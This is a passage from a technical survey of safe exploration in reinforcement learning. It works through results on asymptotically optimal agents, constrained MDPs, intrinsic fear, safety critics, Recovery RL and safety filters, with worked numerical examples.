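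An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best value available from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over time. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the strong version requires its probability of choosing the worse machine to fall to zero, while the weak version lets it keep returning to that machine in bursts, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

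Agents with these properties exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces one called Inq. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in, and it considers exploratory plans of every length but follows long ones less often. Epsilon-greedy exploration would not be enough, because random moves that become rarer over time can miss something visible only at rare moments.

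### Why such an agent tries everything

The 2020 theorem depends on a "try everything" lemma, which requires the No Heaven assumption that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment. The agent may receive the highest reward infinitely often, but it can't get close to a point after which it would receive that reward on almost every step.

Take a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that passes a certain button infinitely often. The proof shows that it cannot stop pressing the button:

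1. Suppose the agent presses the button three times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A program can calculate its probabilities, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.
3. The agent never makes a fourth press, so it observes the same things and behaves in the same way in both environments.
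4. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 whenever the agent passes the button. Its own value stays below 1 by some margin, because it receives the same rewards as in the true environment, where the No Heaven assumption holds.
5. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. This contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must press a fourth time, and the same argument applies to every later press. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction from single actions to any computable plan of m steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, the agent carries out every such plan infinitely often.

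Q-learning's convergence proof assumed endless trials of every action, but here the goal of asymptotic optimality requires them. This result depends on the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already receives almost the maximum reward has little to gain from exploring further. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known to them try everything even where the assumption fails.

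One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to rule out that possibility.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and some plan of k steps, started there, destroys the agent with probability at least ε. An agent that tries everything will carry out this plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

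The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. The conclusion for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is slightly weaker. Either the event happens or opportunities to cause it no longer make up a positive share of the agent's time.

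Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it no longer has any way to destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could reach that point only by losing a great deal of its ability. This is plausible for a robot locked in a cupboard, but the formal definition also includes harmless cases, such as a robot whose owner has fenced off the only cliff. The theorem also gives no time limit for the disaster, so an agent that explores very rarely might work for centuries before it happens.

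### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Not every sensible agent is asymptotically optimal. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as it observes outcomes, and takes the actions with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring.

The agent has a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action that gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. Its prior probability is 1/2 that the second action never gives a reward of 1, and 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)) that it starts to do so at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

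At step 0, always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5. Trying the second action once, and staying with it if it pays, has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

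(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will not find out, and it will earn half of what it could for the rest of its existence.

In this example, a failed trial loses only one step's reward. If a failed trial ended all future reward, exploring at step 0 would be worth only 0.25. Waiting would not help, because the probability that the action has begun to yield reward never reaches one half. The Bayesian agent would then always take the safe action and never be harmed, but only because its prior already included the fact that failure is fatal. An agent whose prior left this out would still calculate 0.5875, try the action, and have a three in four chance of destroying itself.

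### When the agent can decline to act

In Heaven or Hell the agent is forced to choose, but Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that can always decline. In each round it receives a list of numbers describing the situation and either abstains, which earns 0 points, or commits by following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 point on average but can bring an arbitrarily large loss. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

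Liaw and Plaut assume that the agent's policy is known to work in one familiar situation, which they place at the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. They also assume that similar inputs have similar results. Specifically, the expected reward for committing changes by at most L points per unit of distance between inputs, a property called Lipschitz continuity.

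Their first impossibility theorem concerns an agent that commits in the first round regardless of the input, as many bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying every option once. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, some reward function gives this agent infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward of 1 − L × distance. With L = 1, suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average distance and the average loss are both infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability below 1.

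The loss in any single run is still finite, and the theorem doesn't apply if very unfamiliar inputs are rare enough that the average distance is finite. The theorem's main use is to show that the agent has to check how unfamiliar an input is before acting on it.

In the second theorem, caution doesn't help either. The run has T rounds, and every input is at distance T from the origin. Committing either always brings 1 point or brings 1 − L × distance, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. Both reward functions give the same reward at the origin, so the agent can't use its knowledge of that familiar situation to distinguish them.

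Suppose T = 1,000, L = 1 and the two functions are equally likely. An agent that ever commits has a 50% chance of losing 999 points on its first attempt, so its expected regret is at least 499.5. An agent that never commits has a 50% chance of missing 1,000 points, so its expected regret is 500. No mixture of the two strategies does much better, and the average loss per round does not fall with longer runs.

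This is Heaven or Hell with the option to abstain safely. An agent that always abstains loses nothing and harms nobody, but it never earns anything. Caution therefore still protects the agent when every input is unfamiliar, but it doesn't let the agent find out whether acting would be worthwhile. Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret for inputs from a fixed distribution.

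They acknowledge that no loss in their model is strictly irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. They suggest traps as a better model of catastrophe.

### Counting the unsafe trials

The results so far show that some harm is unavoidable without further knowledge, but they don't show how much. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) answer this question for learners that can survive damage. Each option in their bandit problem either never causes damage or causes it with some fixed probability on each trial, and the learner receives a signal when damage occurs. The learner permanently drops an option the first time it causes damage.

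This rule never drops a safe option. An unsafe option that causes damage with probability μ on each trial takes an average of 1/μ trials to cause damage for the first time. Castellano and colleagues call the total number of trials of unsafe options, harmful or not, the exposure. The expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe options.

With three unsafe options that have damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the expected exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 trials, and less if the run ends before the learner has dropped all three. The option with the lowest damage probability accounts for most of this exposure. By the time the learner has dropped all three, it has suffered exactly three damage events, one from each option.

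If seven safe options are also available and the learner picks at random among those that remain, a second bound limits the expected number of trials needed to find all three unsafe ones to about 1,270. Once the learner has found them, exposure stops growing. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with regret in ordinary bandit problems, which keeps growing, and argue that finding the safe options is easier than finding the best one.

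The rule assumes that the learner survives each damage event. If damage destroys the learner, the first of the three events ends the run before the learner can drop anything. Castellano and colleagues state that for a model-free method such as theirs, "unsafe events during training are unavoidable".

A designer who accepts a low rate of damage may end up with more of it, because the learner can't drop an option at the first sign of damage and has to collect evidence about the rate. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that compares two hypotheses after every trial. Suppose the designer tolerates a damage rate of up to 10% and wants the test to distinguish higher rates from rates of 5% or less, while dropping a good option at most 5% of the time. Their bound on the expected number of trials of each unsafe option is then about 146, so an option with a damage rate just above 10%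 could cause about 15 damage events before the learner drops it.

In problems with many states, the count applies to state-action pairs. In the cliff grid, where every unsafe pair causes damage on its first trial, the elimination rule leads to eleven falls, the same number as trying every pair once. Castellano and colleagues also cover damage that appears some steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The learner marks a pair as unsafe if it causes damage or can lead to a state in which every action is already marked. Their bound on the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe pairs grows in proportion to the delay plus one. The bound assumes that the learner can sample any pair it chooses.

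### What a run without failures shows

The elimination rule can prove that an option is unsafe but never that it is safe. For example, an option with a 0.01 probability of causing damage on each trial has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 trials.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule holds because, when the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a learner needs about 300 trials without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million, which would take more than five years at one trial per minute.

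These trials are themselves dangerous, because if the failure rate is 1%, the 300 trials needed to rule that rate out have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A learner that must avoid even one failure therefore cannot safely collect the evidence that an action is safe. If it also treats each pair of state and action separately, it has to collect that evidence for every pair. The cliff grid has 148 pairs, so bringing the upper limit on each pair's failure rate down to 1% would take 44,400 trials without a failure.

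Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A learner's count of zero likewise means little if its actions do damage that appears late or that its sensors do not detect.

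### Are these only worst cases?

One objection to the 2020 theorem, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, is that real environments are not this hostile. In an online discussion, a commenter observed that the guarantee has to hold even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that somebody who knows they will not change doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that an optimal policy exists for the true environment, but that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

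The objection is strong against the "try everything" lemma, whose proof depends on an environment in which the next press of a button suddenly brings permanent bliss. A designer who excludes such environments removes the reason for pressing again, and loses only a guarantee about environments that nobody expects to encounter.

The objection is weaker against Heaven or Hell, which requires only two untried actions and no information to tell them apart, as with two unlabelled valves in a chemical plant. The objection does not apply to the counts of unsafe trials, because these are not worst cases. The figure of 112 trials is an expected value for ordinary random failures.

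Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter on AI alignment, argued in the same discussion that some exploration can be safe. Shah tries new foods without knowing whether they will taste good, but is confident that they will not be poisonous. This requires a model good enough to distinguish harmless uncertainty from dangerous uncertainty, and Shah noted that such exploration differs from the usual kind in reinforcement learning.

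The researcher Wei Dai asked why the paper did not recommend Bayesian agents, since they can stop when exploring further is not worth the risk. Cohen answered that almost every policy is optimal for some prior, so being Bayesian does not ensure a good balance between learning and staying safe. The fatal-trial example supports him, because the same method leads to permanent caution under one prior and a 75% risk of destruction under another.

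### What each added assumption changes

Four kinds of added assumption appear in the literature on safe exploration, and each works against some of these results and not others.

| Added assumption | Heaven or Hell | "Try everything" theorem | Infinite regret from an incautious first action | No sublinear regret when all inputs are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar states behave alike | No help, because neither action resembles a known one | Excludes some of the imagined heavens | Helps if the agent can also abstain | No help, because the theorem already assumes it |
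| Prior knowledge | Solves it if it identifies hell | Defeats it if it excludes the imagined heavens | Defeats it if it limits the possible loss | Defeats it if it covers the unfamiliar inputs |
| A helper | Solves it if the helper knows the answer | Avoids it by giving up asymptotic optimality | Defeats it if the agent asks before acting | Defeats it if the helper knows the unfamiliar inputs |
| A fallback | Avoids hell but gives up heaven | No help while the agent must be asymptotically optimal | Defeats it if the agent uses the fallback on unfamiliar inputs | Prevents harm but not regret |

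Similarity helps only near something familiar. If committing brings 1 point at the origin and L is 0.1, the expected reward cannot be negative anywhere within a distance of 10, so the agent can act there without an expected loss. At a distance of 1,000, the expected loss could be as large as 99 points. Similarity can also reduce repeated harm. A learner that knew the cliff was the same along its whole length could learn from one fall instead of ten, but it would still have to fall once.

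Prior knowledge can also prevent the first failure if it covers the action that would cause it. In the example with 112 unsafe trials, a designer who knows about the option with a 1% damage rate and removes it in advance avoids up to 100 trials but only one of the three damage events. Prior knowledge can also be a policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves sublinear regret for an algorithm that starts from policies available before learning, although the algorithm learns over repeated episodes.

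The guarantee changes when the learner has a mentor, who must know how to avoid the catastrophe. Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration to the mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run. Plaut and colleagues combine a mentor with the similarity assumption and obtain sublinear regret even when some actions are irreversible.

A fallback has to be available when the agent needs it. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining gives a reward of exactly 0 on every input, which suits a diagnostic program that can leave a case to a doctor. A helicopter in flight cannot abstain because doing nothing would crash it, so its fallback has to be a policy that can already hover or land.

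## Can danger be learned from the harm already observed?

The simplest way to teach a learner about danger is to subtract a large penalty from its reward whenever it fails. This requires only a signal that a failure has happened, not a model, a mentor or a fallback policy. More elaborate methods use the same signal to set the penalty's size automatically, or to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a failure later.

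### Large penalties and rare failures

A penalty has no effect until the learner has incurred it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for a trip by a shortcut and 0.5 for a longer route. One shortcut trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, which carries a penalty of 10,000 points. The shortcut averages about −9 points per trip, so the robot should never take it. But every shortcut trip before the first crash earns 1 point, so the robot's estimate of the shortcut's value approaches 1. The robot has a 61% chance of making 500 shortcut trips without a crash, and a larger penalty would not change that.

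When the crash comes, a learner with a step size of 0.1 lowers the value to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −999.1, and the robot switches to the longer route. If it still tries the shortcut occasionally to explore, each trip without a crash moves the value a tenth of the way back towards 1. After 73 such trips the value is above 0.5, and the shortcut becomes the robot's regular route again. The chance that all 73 trips avoid a crash is 93%. A penalty ten times as large would delay the robot's return to the shortcut as its regular route by only 21 more of these exploratory trips.

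A learner that averages all its trips with equal weight doesn't have this second problem. After one crash in 1,000 trips, its estimate is about −9, which is correct.

### How neural networks forget failures

When a learner stores its action values in a table, its estimate for a dangerous move changes only when it makes that move again. A neural network computes every action value from the same weights, so training on safe situations also changes the estimates for dangerous ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can lead a learner back to failures it had stopped making.

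They tested a deep Q-network (DQN), which runs Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A DQN stores recent moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Once the learner avoids failures, newer moves push the old failures out of the buffer, and nothing then keeps the values near the danger low. Storing every move forever keeps the failures in the buffer, but training may still rarely sample them. If 10 of a million stored moves are failures and each training step samples 32 moves, only about one step in 3,100 includes a failure.

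Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to demonstrate the problem. The player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right on each turn, with some noise. The reward equals the position, so higher is better, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is to go left above a certain point and right below it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it came to always move right and fell off the top.

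The DQN's failure rate leveled off instead of falling to zero on a version of the pole-balancing task from the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the stored failures more often during training, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN.

### Intrinsic fear

Intrinsic fear is a method that trains a second network, called the fear model, to recognise danger. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the learner puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is called the fear radius. The fear model learns to distinguish the two groups, and half of its training examples always come from the danger buffer, however rare catastrophes have become.

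For each state s, the fear model outputs a number F(s) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a catastrophe is close. Q-learning then uses a lower target for a move that leads to state s′:

new target = usual target − λ · F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The learner now incurs the penalty several moves before the catastrophe, and still does after a long period without one.

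In *Adventure Seeker*, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every learner stopped falling within 14 runs. On the pole-balancing task, a small radius worked on only some attempts. In the bad attempts, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to prevent it. In the better ones, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20 for this task.

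They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, it scored more points and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In *Freeway*, where the player has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while intrinsic fear learned quickly. In *Seaquest*, intrinsic fear scored more points but lost about as many lives, possibly because the extra points were worth more than the penalty.

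Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the learner can lose because of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, the learner loses at most λε in average reward per move. With ε = 1% and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.005. With λ = 40, the factor from *Adventure Seeker*, it is 0.4, a large part of the maximum of 1.

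The assumption that good behaviour stays away from danger does not always hold. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves. The best shave brings the blade close to injuring the customer, so a strong penalty for approaching danger would also make the robot a poor barber.

### A limit on expected cost

With a penalty, the designer has to decide how many points a crash is worth. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this by setting a limit b on the total constraint cost, which it counts separately from reward. The task is then to

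maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and V_c(π) is the expected total constraint cost. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and everything else costs 0, V_c(π) is the probability of failure per episode.

The limit applies to an average, so it permits individual disasters. Suppose one robot scratches a wall on every run, at a cost of 1. Another does no damage on 999 runs out of 1,000 but destroys equipment on the remaining run, at a cost of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, so a limit of 1 permits both. Similarly, a policy that fails in 3% of episodes satisfies a limit of 0.03, although it fails about 300 times in 10,000 episodes.

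A limit of zero rules out every policy with any chance of failure, but the learner still has to find out which policies those are.

### The Lagrangian method

A common way to solve the constrained problem turns it back into a problem with a penalty and adjusts the penalty during learning. The learner tries to maximise

V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − b)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the number of reward points that one unit of constraint cost is worth. After each batch of episodes, the learner updates the multiplier:

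λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V_c − b))

Here V_c is the average cost just observed and η is a step size. The penalty rises if that cost was above the limit and falls if it was below.

Suppose the failure limit b is 0.03, the step size η is 10 and the penalty λ starts at 0. In the first 100 episodes the learner fails 23 times, so λ rises by 10 × (0.23 − 0.03) = 2. In the next 100 it fails 13 times, and λ rises to 3. In the third 100 it fails 3 times, which matches the limit, so λ stays at 3. The early failures raised the penalty, but the learner has now failed 39 times in 300 episodes, and the limit allowed only 9.

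If the fourth batch has no failures, λ falls to 2.7. The penalty keeps falling as long as the learner stays below the limit, and may become too weak to prevent failures. The policy can therefore alternate between too cautious and too reckless. A designer can start with a higher λ to reduce the early failures, but has to guess its value, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Constrained policy optimization

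In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization, which tries to satisfy the cost limit at every update, not only at the end. At each update, the learner looks for the best new policy whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities are close to those of the current policy. The policies must be close because the learner estimates the new policy's cost from data that the current policy collected, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the two policies visit different states.

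The method measures the distance between the policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over states, and keeps it below a number δ. If a policy that meets both conditions exists, the expected cost of the new policy is at most

b + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that results from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the current one. For δ = 0.01, ε_C = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the second term is about 0.13, so a limit of 0.03 on the probability of failure becomes a guarantee of 0.16. With γ = 0.99 the second term is 14, and the guarantee says nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1.

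The guarantee covers the expected cost of each updated policy, not the cost of each episode. It doesn't cover the policy the learner starts with, and it assumes the learner can calculate expected costs exactly.

Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei compared these methods in 2019 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles and other hazards. They measured the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the final policy, so that early accidents counted too. The Lagrangian methods roughly met the cost limit by the end of training. Constrained policy optimization exceeded it on nearly all the tasks, which the researchers attributed to approximation errors.

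### What permitting a small violation saves

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many episodes a learner needs to find a good policy within a cost limit. Their learner has no simulator, so it collects data by acting. The problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and the final policy must come within ε of the best possible reward. They considered two versions of the problem, and the results leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

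In the relaxed version, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. The learner then needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as the lowest number possible without any constraint. In the strict version, the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, and the learner needs about

SAH⁵ / (ε² · ζ²)

episodes. Here ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy available. The strict version therefore takes (H/ζ)² times as many episodes. With H = 20, a limit of 3 and a safest policy that costs 1, ζ is 2 and the ratio is 100. If the safest policy costs 2.8, the ratio is 10,000.

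The difference comes from the margin for error. To satisfy the strict limit despite imperfect estimates, the learner aims for a lower limit, b − ζε/(2H). In the first example, with ε = 1, this leaves a margin of 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the relaxed version. Halving the error of an estimate takes four times as much data, so a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many episodes.

"Zero violation" in the strict version applies to the expected cost of the returned policy, not to the training episodes. The returned policy is a random mixture of all the policies used during training, so some of them can exceed the limit as long as the average does not. Liu and colleagues also bound the total violation during training, but they let an episode below the limit cancel out one above it.

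The algorithm is model-based and explores by being optimistic about both reward and safety. It adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts a bonus from their cost, so it treats them as safer than the data indicate. This helps it learn quickly but would be dangerous on a real machine. The strict version also requires the designer to know ζ in advance.

A model-free learner can match these rates if it has a risk-free simulator like the one assumed in the sample counts for Q-learning. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) showed this for discounted problems with a finite number of states.

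### Safety critics

The learner can't determine from a limit on average cost whether its next action is dangerous. Failures also tend to become unavoidable before they happen. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. It hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't prevent a crash. The learner therefore has to estimate the risk that an action will lead to failure several steps later.

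A safety critic makes this estimate in much the same way as SARSA estimates reward. For each state s and action a, it estimates the risk Q_risk(s, a) that the current policy will fail at some later point. Its target is 1 if the agent has failed, and otherwise

γ_risk · (average of Q_risk(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy may take next)

Here γ_risk is a discount factor, and when it is 1 the estimate is the probability of ever failing.

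Suppose an action leads to a state where the policy chooses equally often between two actions with risks of 0 and 0.8. With γ_risk = 0.9, the target for the first action's risk is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, it becomes 0.18 after one update, 0.27 after two and 0.315 after three. A learner that rejects every action with an estimated risk above 0.3 therefore rejects this one after the third update. It can make all three updates from the same stored move, so it doesn't have to take the action three times.

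This is an advantage over a plain penalty because the learner can check an action before taking it. But the critic can learn to warn of danger only if the data includes a failure. Without one, its training targets contain only its own earlier guesses.

### Critics that overestimate risk

The critic's most important errors are about actions the learner has not tried. In the cliff grid, the initial zeros made untried moves look good. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic designed to make untried actions look dangerous instead.

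Besides fitting the critic to the usual targets, training raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. These changes roughly cancel for actions that are common in both groups. If the policy favours an action the learner has rarely tried, the estimate is mostly raised, so the critic tends to overestimate that action's risk.

Before each move, the learner draws an action from its policy and checks its estimated risk. If the risk is above a threshold, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The learner resets the threshold after each round of training to

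(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the learner has recently failed in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative, so no probability can pass and the learner always takes the action that looks safest. The same critic also constrains the policy updates, through a Lagrange multiplier and a limit on how far the policy can change at once.

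Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy stays below a bound. This bound has the same extra term as the guarantee for constrained policy optimization, but overestimating the risk lowers the bound, so a critic that is pessimistic enough can bring the failure rate below χ. If χ also shrinks over time at the right rate, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of moves, so a run 100 times as long could have ten times as many failures. But in Castellano and colleagues' bandit problem, the number of unsafe trials eventually stops growing.

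The experiments used five simulated tasks: two mazes with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and learned the tasks about as well or better. Constrained policy optimization also came close to zero failures, but later in training. In the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

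A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0, there were quite a few failures, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop to the specified level. The researchers expected some failures, because their method needs no earlier data and learns about danger only from the failure signal.

### Recovery RL

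One way to reduce the early failures is to train the critic on examples of failure before exploration starts. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does this with recorded moves that include failures, and uses two policies instead of one. The task policy is trained only to earn reward. If the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. The system has to learn this fallback policy too, by training it to minimise the estimated risk.

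When the recovery policy takes over, the learner stores the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns that proposing a risky action leads to a detour. Without this step, the system rarely completed its task.

The researchers collected the earlier data for the navigation tasks by placing the agent at various points and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided a robot's gripper towards the target block and added random movements near it, so that the gripper was likely to knock something over. They supplied 20,000 recorded moves for one of these tasks, which involved pulling a block out from among others, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. The failures in these recordings are in addition to those that happened during learning.

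Without initial training on the recordings, the method performed much worse. When the researchers kept this training but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards, performance dropped far less. Much of the safety therefore came from failures that people had arranged in advance, under conditions they could control.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of its successes to its failures during training, with one added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a surgical research robot that had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. All the methods with a safety critic received the same recorded data, so the advantage did not come from extra information.

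The score measures how efficiently a method learns, but not how much harm it does. A learner with 999 successes and 99 failures scores 10, and so does one with 99 successes and 9 failures. The researchers also reported successes and failures separately, and Recovery RL was generally among the safest methods. Any method with fewer failures also had fewer successes.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the policy couldn't avoid it. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than a model-free one, which suggests that the learner needs a good response as well as a good warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the warning to call a human supervisor in such cases.

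### A safety filter from Q-learning

Sue and colleagues built a filter with ordinary Q-learning and a special safety reward. The agent receives up to 1 point for each move outside the unsafe region, with more points the further away it is. Entering the region at step t brings a penalty of

1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ))

which grows over time to cancel the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a fixed penalty of 100 that is 200 moves away counts as only 13, while the moves before it can add up to 87 points. A state from which failure is unavoidable could therefore have a high value. With the growing penalty, the value of such a state is always negative, and the value of a state from which the agent can stay safe is always positive.

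The filter lets through any action whose safety value is above a threshold and replaces every other action with the one that has the highest safety value. If the values are exact and the agent starts in a safe state, a threshold of zero keeps it safe. Learned values are not exact, so Sue and colleagues raised the threshold, which makes the filter more cautious. They tested this more cautious filter on a simulated car whose shortest route led through a forbidden area. The table gives averages over ten training runs, measured after training.

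| Method | Average reward per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Lagrangian method with a penalty that shrinks to zero | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Standard Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

A large penalty was enough to produce a safe final policy here, but it reduced performance on the task. The filter earned more reward than the other methods that were always safe, although rewards varied considerably between runs. It also worked with policies it had not been trained alongside. Even a policy that chose actions at random stayed safe with the filter, and the lowest share of safe episodes for any policy was 98.8%.

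These figures describe the finished filter. The guarantee doesn't apply while the agent is still learning the safety values, and the agent learns about the unsafe region by entering it. To test the filter on a soft robotic limb, Sue and colleagues trained it in a simulator they built from recordings of the limb's random movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the 30-degree limit on bending, but with a high threshold the filter still kept the real limb within the limit.

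### Counting the ways to stay safe

A failure signal changes abruptly at the edge of danger, so a learner may get little warning before crossing it. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure that declines gradually. A state's measure is the number of actions that leave the agent able to avoid failure indefinitely, or the size of the range of such actions if actions are continuous. The agent judges an action by the measure of the state it leads to.

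One example is a spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity gets stronger as the ship descends. The ship can fall freely or use either of two levels of thrust. At the lowest height from which it can still avoid a crash, only one of these three actions will prevent one. One step lower, the ship has not crashed yet, but no action can save it. A pilot who saw the number of safe actions decrease would know to climb before reaching that point.

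The learner doesn't know these numbers at first and estimates them from its own failures. An action that leads directly to a failure has a value of zero, and if every action in some state has a value of zero, so does any action that leads to that state. A statistical model called a Gaussian process extends the estimates to similar states and actions and measures how uncertain each estimate is. The learner then tries the action with the most uncertain estimate among those that are probably safe.

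In a simulated spaceship task, 8% of 250 trials, or about 20, ended in a crash. A simulated running leg failed at the same rate, about 40 times in 500 trials. Where the measure declined smoothly towards the edge of the safe region, the learner found the edge with few or no failures. At one edge the measure dropped suddenly, and the learner had to fail many times to find it.

For the running leg, Heim and colleagues started the method from a known way of running and took some of the model's settings from a simulation whose spring was 20% too soft. Even with this help, the method has no safety guarantee until its estimates have converged. They recommend it for systems that are hard to model and whose failures are costly but not critical, such as robots with soft parts and small or medium-sized legged robots.

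## Can exploration be confined to behaviour known to be safe?

A learner that starts with no knowledge of danger can discover it only by failing or by studying others' failures. But designers often know at least one safe way to act. A learner can start there and try something new only when the worst plausible result is acceptable. Judging that result requires outside knowledge, such as a limit on how fast results can change, a policy to fall back on, or a rule that rejects dangerous actions.

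### SafeOpt

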